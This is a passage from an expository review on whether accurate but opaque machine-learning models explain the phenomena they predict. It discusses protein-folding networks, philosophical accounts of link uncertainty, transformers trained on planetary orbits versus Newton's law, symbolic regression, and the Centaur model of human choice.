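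Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, found a related division of labour in ESMFold, which uses a language model trained on protein sequences instead of searching for a protein's evolutionary relatives. When they used the language model's internal values to predict which amino acids touch, adding values from the part of the network that works out the shape raised the AUC by 0.32. For properties of single amino acids, the language model's values were enough.

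A network may still apply its chemistry inconsistently. Boltz-1 responded to charge in Lu and colleagues' experiments, but it was also one of the four models that Masters and colleagues tested. When they replaced ATP's negative charges with positive ones, which the pocket should repel, Boltz-1 moved the molecule only partly out, and only at the highest charge. The two stages are also stages of the network's calculation, and a real protein need not follow the same order, with charges first and distances afterwards.

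### Can people understand the world through an opaque model?

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity, is the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network. Link uncertainty is a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

One of her examples is a model that anyone can follow. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling placed two kinds of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. The board ended up segregated. This gave a *how-possibly* explanation, which describes a mechanism that could segregate a city. A *how-actually* explanation identifies the mechanism that really does. Schelling's model offered no such explanation until later research found some evidence that these preferences affect where people live, and that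 step didn't require knowing more about the model itself.

Sullivan says the same of Deep Patient, a network trained on the records of 700,000 hospital patients. It shows that past records can be used to predict schizophrenia, but it doesn't explain why certain entries are associated with the disease. She thinks a list of the network's weights wouldn't help much, and that researchers would need evidence that the patterns it relies on are connected with the causes of schizophrenia.

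Sullivan's distinction fits AlphaFold well. Years of blind tests link its predicted shapes to real ones, but there is very little evidence linking its calculations to the way proteins fold. Opacity makes that evidence harder to collect. Researchers could tell from Schelling's rule what to ask people about, but until someone finds out what a folding network computes, they have no proposed mechanism to look for in real proteins. Sullivan agrees that people could learn little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. But she thinks neural networks are less opaque than that, because their makers know how they trained them and can check roughly which features they use.

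Reliabilists, such as the philosopher Juan Durán, hold that a good enough test record can justify believing a model's output even if nobody can explain it. People trust thermometers on the same basis. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, accept this for predictions, but they deny that it extends to claims about mechanism, even if the model comes with a perfect explanation. They describe the situation as a chain:

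$$f\;\leftarrow\;h^*\;\leftarrow\;g^*$$

Here $f$ is the phenomenon, $h^*$ is a trained model that approximates it, and $g^*$ is an explanation that approximates the model. The explanation might come from SHAP or from *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to work out a network's internal computations. Scientists check $h^*$ by comparing its predictions with outcomes, and $g^*$ by comparing it with the model. Neither check tests whether the model gets its results the way nature does.

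Oh and Jin go through three cases, each with a better model than the last:

- **The model relies on an accident of its data.** DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Faithful explanations showed that the networks relied partly on the markers for left and right that hospitals put on the images. People could tell that this was a mistake only because they knew about X-rays. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.
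- **The accident holds wherever anyone can test.** Suppose sick patients always lie differently from healthy ones. A model that detects posture then makes the same predictions as one that detects disease, and more data of the same kind can't separate them. A sick patient whom someone deliberately positioned like a healthy one could.
- **The model is right about every input.** It may still work differently from the phenomenon. Sullivan describes two programs for computing factorials (such as $4!=4\times3\times2\times1$). One keeps a running product, while the other postpones all the multiplications until it has counted down to 1. Both are always right, so a faithful account of one program could be a false account of a calculator that uses the other.

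To close the gap, scientists need evidence from outside the chain. Oh and Jin mention independent theory, findings from similar systems whose workings are known, mechanisms that already have experimental support, and experiments on the phenomenon itself. Lu and colleagues' result about charge has some such support, because chemists already knew that opposite charges on facing strands can stabilise a hairpin. To show that charge acts early in folding, researchers would have to swap charged amino acids in a real protein and measure whether the hairpin then forms sooner or later.

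Developers can also build known causes into a model before training it. A faithful explanation may then describe the real mechanism, but Oh and Jin point out that the developers supplied this part of the knowledge. Below the level of detail the developers specified, the network can still work in ways they did not design.

Oh and Jin are right about mechanisms, but their argument applies to transparent models too. Shintani's binding equation is readable and predicts every amount at equilibrium, but it doesn't show how fast the molecules bind. The third case also seems weaker for what-if questions, which Oh and Jin include in a phenomenon's structure. If a model were right about every possible sequence, a biologist could run it to find out how any mutation changes the final shape, without needing an explanation. The biologist still wouldn't learn the order in which the parts fold, because the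 model doesn't output that.

### Which aims suffer, and whether science is changing its aims

Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, argues that opacity hinders only some scientific aims. In cancer genomics, his example, biologists who want to explain how a cancer develops must match a model's parts and their relations to genes and processes in the cell, which he considers impossible with large networks. Biologists who want to sort tumours into molecular types can check the types against clinical and laboratory measurements without knowing how the network arrived at them. Similarly, a chemist looking for a drug may need only a protein's finished shape, while someone studying Alzheimer's disease, in which proteins misfold, needs to know how folding goes wrong.

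Ratti adds that the tools biologists use can influence their aims. If opaque models are good at classification and bad at explanation, biologists who adopt them may come to work more on classification.

Some evidence suggests a similar shift across science. *From inference to prediction* (Méndez Isla, Larivière and Kozlowski, 2026) analyses 4.9 million publications from 1990 to 2025 that named at least one of 255 machine-learning techniques in the title or abstract. It classes linear and logistic regression as techniques for inference, which researchers use to understand how particular variables are related, and neural networks and boosting as techniques for prediction. Since 2016 the two regressions have made up a shrinking share of these publications, especially in the health, life and social sciences. In the health and social sciences their use has also grown more slowly than the literature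 as a whole, so the growth in neural-network papers doesn't fully explain their shrinking share.

Méndez Isla and colleagues describe two waves. From 2015 to 2021, researchers turned to deep networks, which they could at least train themselves and describe in their papers. Since 2022, the fastest growth has been in large language models such as ChatGPT. When these models are commercial, scientists control little beyond the prompt, and the company can change the model without telling them.

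These counts measure the techniques that authors mention, which is an imperfect guide to what they want to know. The Pittsburgh pneumonia team chose logistic regression to predict deaths, and this study would count that as inference. Authors may also leave a routine regression out of the abstract. Logistic regression was still the most common technique over the whole period, appearing in 11% of the publications.

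## Planetary orbits: whether an accurate predictor contains the law

Researchers can't check a folding network's calculations against the true mechanism of folding, because nobody knows it in full. With planetary orbits they can, because the law has been known since the 17th century. Two models of planetary motion were famous by then. Johannes Kepler worked out from observations that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the length of its year, $T$, depends on its average distance from the Sun, $a$. With $T$ in Earth years and $a$ in multiples of the Earth's distance,

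$$T^2=a^3$$

Isaac Newton later gave the force between any two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at a distance $r$, where $G$ is a constant:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

Combined with Newton's laws of motion, this yields Kepler's ellipses and a more general version of his formula, $T^2=4\pi^2a^3/(GM)$, where $M$ is the mass of the star. If a planet is as far from its star as the Earth is from the Sun, but the star is four times as heavy as the Sun, Newton's version gives a year of six months. Kepler's version doesn't work for this planet, because the Sun's mass is built into its units.

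Newton's law also covers moons and projectiles. A stone near the ground accelerates downwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone, so by Newton's law it should accelerate towards the Earth at $9.8/60^2=0.0027$ metres per second squared, which matches its actual acceleration. But the two models forecast a planet's path around the Sun almost equally well, so we can't tell from forecasts of that path alone which model a predictor uses.

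### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained on orbits had learned Newton's law. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, which turned each orbit into a sequence of symbols, and trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to predict the next symbol.

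The network predicted well. On new solar systems, its squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position, and about 1,000 times smaller when predicting 100 steps ahead.

Next they fine-tuned the network, which means training it further on a little new data, so that it would output forces instead of positions. For our own solar system they supplied the true force at 1% of the points, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They repeated the exercise on 10,000 simulated systems, using only the size of the force, and searched for a formula that would give the network's predictions from the two masses and the distance. They ran the search on five random samples of the predictions:

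| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of these formulas leave out distance, and none contains both masses. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. A more cautious reading is that its predictions follow no short law, so the search returns a different poor formula each time.

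The search itself did not cause the failure. In a control, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of a very simple method. That method was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and it copied the force from the most similar labelled cases.

However, that control had an advantage. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, so the network could learn the mass only from the two labelled forces it received for each test system. This can't explain the failure on our own solar system, where the researchers had rescaled each planet's forces so that its mass didn't matter. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does depend on both masses. The resulting formula was $m_1/e^r$, which shrinks with distance but is still wrong.

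### How a model generalises from a little new data

Suppose a force is 36 units at distance 1 and 9 units at distance 2. Assuming a straight-line relation gives a prediction of −18 at distance 3, while assuming an inverse-square law gives 4. Both relations fit the data perfectly, so the predictions differ only because of the assumptions. A learning method's *inductive bias* is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others. If a network has organised orbits by Newton's quantities, it should need only a few examples of a new quantity that depends on them to generalise correctly.

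Vafa and colleagues built a general test on this idea. They created 100 small data sets, each with answers given by a simple function of a planet's position, velocity and mass. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the network on each, then compared the copies' predictions on other orbits. A network that relied on Newton's quantities would make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This network often made different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different states.

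Experiments with the board game Othello suggest what such networks learn instead. Vafa and colleagues took a network that almost always predicted legal moves and fine-tuned it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one. The network had learned little about the board beyond what predicting the next move required.

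They also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the positions of a planet and ten values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining points were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data. These models have long been superseded, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the team was asking whether AI had made the leap from prediction to a model of the world ("have they done it so far?"), not whether it can.

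### Does the result depend on the training set-up?

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to three design choices.

The first was the 7,000 bins. The network starts with an unrelated random code for each bin, so it has to learn from data which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues examined the trained network that Vafa's team had released and found that it had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit appeared as a fuzzy cloud in its internal map, which makes it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces that depend on them. They recommend using fewer bins or feeding in the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

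A second problem with ordinary numbers was that small errors built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, and planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to recover from such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins.

The network still didn't use Newton's law, and this was due to the third choice, how many past positions it could see. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, Newton's laws give the next position from just the last two:

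$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}-GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues trained networks that could see different numbers of positions. They then tried to calculate various physical quantities as weighted sums of each network's internal values, a method called a *linear probe*. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation that the probe accounts for:

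| Positions visible | $R^2$ for the force | $R^2$ for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network given two positions seems to calculate forces, as Newton would, while the network given 100 seems to fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler would. The second network also predicted more accurately, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

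Vafa's result partly reflects one training set-up, and it doesn't show that transformers can't learn forces. But the follow-up is even stronger evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model contains the law. A researcher who picked the network with the lowest error would have picked the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues tried two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's equation, and someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know the form of its law.

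Even the two-position network contains only part of Newton's law. Every star in its training data had the same mass, and two positions show how fast a planet is moving but not how strongly its star pulls on it. The network would therefore get the length of the year wrong for a planet orbiting a star four times as heavy. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would perform better in unfamiliar situations, but their evidence comes from probes rather than from tests in those situations.

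Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, raise a different objection, that fine-tuning may destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before fine-tuning it. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates of the force had a correlation of 0.91 with the true values. After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.05, and the network's internal values carried less information about speed and distance. The researchers attribute this to narrow data, since every star in their fine-tuning set had the mass of the Sun. Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it did. None of their networks predicted simulated supernovae well, and probes found almost nothing in the networks before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71.

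This shows that a network can fail Vafa's test and still contain substantial information about forces. It doesn't show that the network predicts orbits by calculating forces. Liu's ellipse-fitting network also gave a fairly good estimate of the force, probably because any network that represents a planet's distance from the sun has most of the information needed. Narrow data also can't easily explain the failure on the 10,000 simulated systems, whose stars Vafa and colleagues describe as ranging from half to five times the Sun's mass. And people usually adapt foundation models to new tasks by fine-tuning them, so knowledge that disappears during fine-tuning is of limited use.

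Networks that control simple machines can also succeed without an accurate model of them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied networks that learn an internal simulation of their surroundings and use it to choose actions, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Some networks that worked from images did the task well even though their simulations became inaccurate within a few steps. For one type of network, the researchers removed the parts that had learned directly from rewards, leaving it to plan with the simulation alone. Its performance on the pole and on a pendulum dropped sharply, so those parts had been compensating for a poor simulation.

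In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) call the orbit experiment the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They argue that people can't extract an explanation that a network never formed, so developers should build networks around reusable mechanisms from the start.

### How a program searches for a formula

Vafa and colleagues found their strange force laws by symbolic regression. Kepler did the same thing by hand when he looked for a pattern in decades of observations, as Cranmer (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, points out. Cranmer's program, PySR, stores each formula as a tree of operations, variables and constants, and breeds formulas roughly as follows:

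1. Create a population of short random formulas.
2. Draw a few at random and usually pick the one with the best score.
3. Copy it and change the copy at random, for example by replacing a plus with a times, or swap a branch with another formula.
4. Put the new formula in the population in place of the oldest one.
5. After many rounds, simplify the formulas algebraically and adjust their constants to fit the data.
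6. Repeat, with several populations running side by side and exchanging formulas, and report the best formula of each length.

The traditional score for a formula is its error plus a penalty for its length, much as CORELS scores rule lists. The length is the number of operations, variables and constants in the formula. (PySR instead adjusts the penalty as it goes, so that no one length takes over the population.)

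One example is Kepler's problem of finding the length of a planet's year from its distance to the Sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth, and its year lasts 11.9 Earth years. The formula $T=a$ gives 5.2 and $T=a\times a$ gives 27. If a random change turns the second $a$ into $\sqrt a$, the formula gives 11.9. It also fits the other planets, so it will be selected in nearly every later comparison.

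Longer formulas are much harder to find. In *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for such programs, PySR recovered about 30% of the equations exactly. It found nearly all of those with one to three operations, but did worse as the equations got longer or the data noisier. Programs that use a language model to suggest formulas score far higher on well-known physics, and *InsightSR* (2026) reports recovering 95% of a standard set of 100 equations. But *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) warns that the language model may be remembering those equations. On problems designed to prevent this, the methods that paper compares found the right formula in fewer than 10% of cases.

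### Recovering gravity from the solar system

Applying symbolic regression directly to the motion of many bodies would take too long. *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) suggested first training a neural network whose parts correspond to those of a physical theory, and then searching for a formula for one part at a time. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did this with 30 years of NASA data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network calculates the acceleration of body $i$ as

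$$\mathbf a_i=\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf f(m_i,m_j,\mathbf r_j-\mathbf r_i)$$

Here $\mathbf f$ is a small neural network that takes in a pair of bodies and outputs the force between them. Each $m_i$ is an adjustable number, except the Sun's, which the researchers fixed at 1. Training adjusts $\mathbf f$ and the other $m_i$ together until the accelerations match the data.

The researchers then ran PySR on the outputs of $\mathbf f$. Of more than 100 million formulas tested, the one with the best score was

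$$\mathbf F=-G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^3}\,\mathbf r$$

This is Newton's law. The $r^3$ becomes $r^2$ because the vector $\mathbf r$ has length $r$. The adjustable numbers turned out to be the bodies' masses, with an average error of 9.1%. Putting the formula into the model in place of $\mathbf f$ and refitting the masses reduced the error to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies such as Venus, which has no moon and so has little effect on anything else in the data. The transparent formula was also more accurate than the network. The network's predicted orbits drifted away from the real ones after several months, while the formula with the refitted masses did as well over three years as Newton's law with the true masses.

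Lemos and colleagues built much of Newton's physics into the network before training. They assumed that bodies act on each other in pairs, that these forces add up, that the force of one body on another is equal and opposite to the force back (Newton's third law), and that acceleration is force divided by mass (his second law). They let forces depend on the relative positions of two bodies, but not on their speeds. They also rotated the data at random so that no direction would be special. They still had to find how the force depends on the distance and the two masses, and they say they could not have found the law without such assumptions. Vafa's transformer had none of them, so comparing the two results shows how much the assumptions help, not that one kind of network understands physics better.

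The same approach has also produced a previously unknown formula. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), it predicts how concentrated dark matter is in a simulation, based on the mass of nearby structures. There is no known law to compare this formula with, and a short formula can fit well and still be wrong.

Internò and colleagues give an example from a simulation of a giant star. They probed a network for the gas's internal energy, the energy of its particles' random motion, and symbolic regression turned the probe's output into

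$$E\approx1.45\,P+0.42\,\rho v^2$$

where $P$ is pressure, $\rho$ density and $v$ the speed at which the gas flows outwards or inwards. The first term is close to the textbook value of $1.5P$. They interpret the second as a correction for the energy of the flow and note that its units are right. But internal energy by definition excludes the energy of the flow. The term may improve the fit because fast-flowing gas in this star differs in other ways, and then it could fail in a star where those differences are absent.

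Lemos and colleagues therefore treat the program's formulas as candidates for further experiments. The history of gravity shows why a short formula that fits the data still needs testing. Mercury's elliptical orbit slowly rotates, turning 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's law predicts. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that changing the exponent in the law from 2 to 2.00000016 would account for the extra rotation. His formula was as short as Newton's and fitted Mercury better, but within about a decade calculations of the Moon's motion had ruled it out. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with equations of a completely different form.

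## Human choices: using an opaque model to improve a theory

Nobody has a law of human choice to check a network against, as there is for planets. Psychologists and economists do have short theories of particular kinds of choice. The best known is *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992. It describes how people choose between gambles, with one curve for how much an amount $x$ matters to them and another for how much weight they give to a probability $p$:

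$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\alpha} & \text{for gains}\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\alpha} & \text{for losses}\end{cases}\qquad w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Kahneman and Tversky estimated $\alpha$ at 0.88 and $\lambda$ at 2.25, so a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain. For gains they estimated $\gamma$ at 0.61, so people overweight small chances and underweight large ones. Suppose someone can have 3 points for certain or an 80% chance of 4 points. The gamble has a higher average (3.2 points), but the theory gives the 80% chance a weight of only 0.607. The gamble is worth $0.607\times4^{0.88}=2.06$ and the certain points are worth $3^{0.88}=2.63$, so the theory predicts that most people will choose the certain points. One more parameter, for randomness, turns the difference between the two values into a probability of choosing each option.

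This calculation is easy to follow, but prospect theory doesn't describe how people learn, plan or explore. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tried to cover all of these with a single opaque model, Centaur.

### How well Centaur predicts

The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers. They fine-tuned it on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments. They had written out each person's session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what they won. Training counted only errors in predicting the participants' responses.

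Binz and colleagues scored the models by the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the choice the person really made. Lower is better. They compared Centaur with unmodified Llama and with 14 specialised models from psychology, including a version of prospect theory:

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
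| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

In the first row, Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% ($e^{-0.44}$), compared with 57% for the specialised models. It predicted better than the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had one. For the second row, the researchers used a magic-carpet version of a game about spaceships that search planets for treasure. Psych-101 doesn't contain that version, and it has no logical reasoning problems. Centaur also predicted better than Llama on six further kinds of experiment that were new to it, although for one of them the difference could easily be chance.

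The comparison was somewhat unfair to the theories. Binz and colleagues fitted each theory with one set of parameters for all participants, while psychologists usually fit a theory to each person. Centaur reads a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, so it can adapt to a cautious or an impatient participant. In the third row, the theory also had to use parameters from a task with two options.

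A person's habits carry over modestly from one task to another. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, had 591 people each do several kinds of task, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their record in a different one. For choices involving risk or delay, predicted from a record of another kind of task, the model scored 0.72 and Centaur scored 0.80 (lower is better). Part of the model's advantage comes from training on these particular tasks, but the improvement also depended on giving it the right person's record.

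### Behaviour without a mind

Most critics accept that Centaur predicts well but dispute what that shows about people. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) thinks this line of work leads to "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that explanation is the main goal of cognitive science and that successful prediction doesn't imply it. According to Kritik Bakis' *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which can show the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently inside.

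In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this from the treasure-hunting game. They described the task to other language models without training them on it, and some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. If several differently trained systems fit equally well, the fit can't show which of them works like a person. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) objects to calling Centaur general, arguing that Centaur does only one task, finishing a story, and that the 160 experiments are 160 stories. This seems to describe the program correctly, but it doesn't make the predictions any less broad.

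When The New York Times (2025) asked Binz whether Centaur offered a new theory of the mind, he answered, "Centaur doesn't really do that yet, at least not out of the box". He hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. Pirolli notes that the team called Centaur the first true unified model of cognition in an earlier draft, then toned the claim down for publication.

Centaur also has abilities that no person has. Bowers (2025) reports that it sometimes repeated a list of 256 digits perfectly, while people can usually manage about seven. This is a failure to predict human behavior. Centaur can copy the digits from the text it reads, and it had evidently not learned that people would forget most of a list that long. Bowers also reports that Centaur responded accurately when asked to respond within one millisecond, but this is weaker evidence of such a failure because a program that only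 reads and writes text has no reaction time to measure.

### Predicting the next choice and acting alone

In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) think an opaque model could be useful as a stand-in for human participants even if it doesn't explain their behaviour, just as AlphaFold is useful without modelling how proteins fold. But a stand-in has to behave like a person when it makes every choice itself, and a model that predicts people's choices well may not do that.

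Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The first machine pays better until halfway through, when the odds reverse, and the player switches after 55 turns. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices. However, a simulated player that follows only this rule never switches.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted the choices of a simple learning formula playing such a game better than Llama did, but when the two models played the game themselves, Centaur adapted less to the reversal, and in some runs it never switched machines. In another slot-machine task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, but Centaur did not. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, it made many more errors than people do.

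Binz and colleagues had also run the second task and reached a more favourable conclusion. Centaur earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Centaur could earn as much as people while behaving differently, but the finding about exploration is harder to reconcile with Namazova's result. Given this disagreement, researchers who want to try out an experiment on Centaur before recruiting people have reason to check the specific effect they care about.

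### Does Centaur use the task?

A person's next choice often resembles their last few, so a model might predict well while ignoring what the experiment is about. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu report that Centaur beat specialised theories even when they removed the task from its input. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best, with three changes to the text:

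- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of what each person saw, chose and won. Centaur still beat the specialised theories on all four tasks.
- They replaced the instructions with an order always to output the letter J. Centaur again beat the theories on all four.
- They deleted everything except the choices. Centaur beat the theories on two of the four.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The second test is weak evidence for that. Centaur's job is to predict what a participant did, and the record shows a participant who often pressed other keys, so a sensible human reader would also ignore the order about J. The first test leaves in sentences such as one saying how many points a tree would have earned, from which a reader can work out much of the task. Only the third test removes the task completely.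 Centaur also predicted significantly worse after every one of these changes. (Its makers had not answered questions about the study when Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* came out.)

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test, on 27 experiments. They used eight smaller language models that they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur. For each change to the text they calculated how much of a model's advantage over random guessing survived:

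$$R=\frac{\ln k-\text{score after the change}}{\ln k-\text{original score}}$$

Here $k$ is the number of possible responses, and $\ln k$ is the score for guessing among them.

| What the model could read | Advantage that survived |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| As above, with vague words like "some points" for what people saw and won | −12% |
| Only the possible responses and the person's earlier choices | −26% |

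So the models depended heavily on what participants saw and won, and much less on the instructions. This is strong evidence that such models don't use only the sequence of choices, though Xie and Zhu may still be right about particular tasks. A well-calibrated model that lacked information would guess and score zero. These models scored below zero, probably in part because the altered text was unlike anything in their training. The test therefore shows what the models rely on, but it doesn't show that earlier choices contain no useful information.

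Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. In an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three unrelated objects, the order carried no information, and shuffling hardly changed the predictions. It did change them in an experiment where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

### Measuring what a theory misses

Someone with a readable theory can use an opaque model without believing the model works like a mind. A theory's score doesn't show how much of its error is noise and how much comes from patterns the theory lacks. An accurate opaque model helps separate the two.

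The economist Drew Fudenberg and colleagues turned this into a measure called *completeness*:

$$\text{completeness}=\frac{\text{error of a naive guess}-\text{error of the theory}}{\text{error of a naive guess}-\text{error of the opaque model}}$$

If a naive guess has an error of 100, the theory 70 and the opaque model 60, then at least 40 units of error are avoidable and the theory avoids 30 of them, which makes it 75% complete. Someone who looked only at the drop from 100 to 70 might think that most of the avoidable error remained.

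The same calculation works for Centaur's scores. In the magic-carpet game each choice was between two options, so guessing scores $\ln 2=0.69$. The specialised theory scored 0.61 and Centaur 0.51, which makes the theory about 45% complete.

Completeness can fall without any change to the theory. If a better opaque model reduced the error in the first example to 50, the same theory would be 60% complete. A completeness figure is an upper limit, because nobody knows whether the best opaque model so far captures every pattern.

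The theory and the opaque model should also have the same information. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on two experiments, one on gambles and one on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. When Centaur was given a person's earlier choices, it predicted better than a conventional estimate of the best possible score, because that estimate ignores patterns across successive choices. When it had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialised theories, and both reached about half of the estimated limit. A comparison with this restricted version would make the theories look 100% complete, although they missed about half of what was predictable. If they were compared with the full version instead, they would score worse for missing habits they were never meant to describe.

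Oh and Gobet think models like theirs can estimate the limit for the kinds of experiments they were trained on. Their eight models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on these experiments, close to Centaur, and under some training settings a model with 0.6 billion adjustable numbers did as well as Centaur, which has 70 billion. This looks like a ceiling, though the training method could also be holding the scores back. Oh and Gobet's 18 new experiments came from Psych-201, which *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) describes as a successor to Psych-101 with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. Scores on the new experiments ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, and the larger models were clearly better, so the models don't yet provide a trustworthy limit for unfamiliar experiments.

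### Three ways to turn predictions into theory

Completeness measures how much a theory is missing but doesn't identify what is missing. One way to identify it is to put flexible neural networks inside the theory and relax its assumptions one at a time. Joshua Peterson and colleagues did this in 2021 with the largest experiment on gambles up to then, covering about 13,000 choice problems. They first kept the standard form, in which people multiply the value of each outcome by a weight for its probability, and let a network learn the shape of the value curve. According to Oh and Gobet, the network learned prospect theory's S-shaped curve without being given it. The researchers then relaxed the form itself, and predictions improved when the value of an outcome could depend on the rest of the problem, which prospect theory doesn't allow.

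Peterson's team ended with a model that has two value curves and two probability curves. People can read the curves, but a network sets how they are mixed for each problem, so the model is partly opaque. The theory still needs work on the part the network handles.

A second method is to look at the cases that the opaque model gets right and the theory gets wrong. Mayank Agrawal, Peterson and Thomas Griffiths named it *scientific regret minimization* in 2020. Many of a theory's worst errors come from people behaving unpredictably, and this method leaves those out. Researchers later trained networks on 82.8 million moves in a four-in-a-row game and used them to find systematic failures in a theory of how players plan. They could not have seen these failures in the raw data.

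The method normally needs a very large data set to train the opaque model. Binz and colleagues used Centaur instead, on an experiment with fewer than 100 participants. People chose between two products after seeing whether each of four experts, who were right 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, had rated it positively. The work went as follows:

1. The team asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its answers was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the best expert.
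2. They wrote this rule as a formula. It fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, with an AIC (a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters) of 181.7. Centaur's was 72.5.
3. They looked at the ten choices where Centaur's lead over the formula was greatest. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings but a better expert behind it.
4. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting ratings and following the best expert. The AIC fell to 71.7, level with Centaur.

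In the new formula, a product with ratings $x_1$ to $x_4$ (1 for positive, 0 otherwise) gets the score

$$\sigma\,(x_1+0.5x_2+0.25x_3+0.125x_4)+(1-\sigma)(x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4)$$

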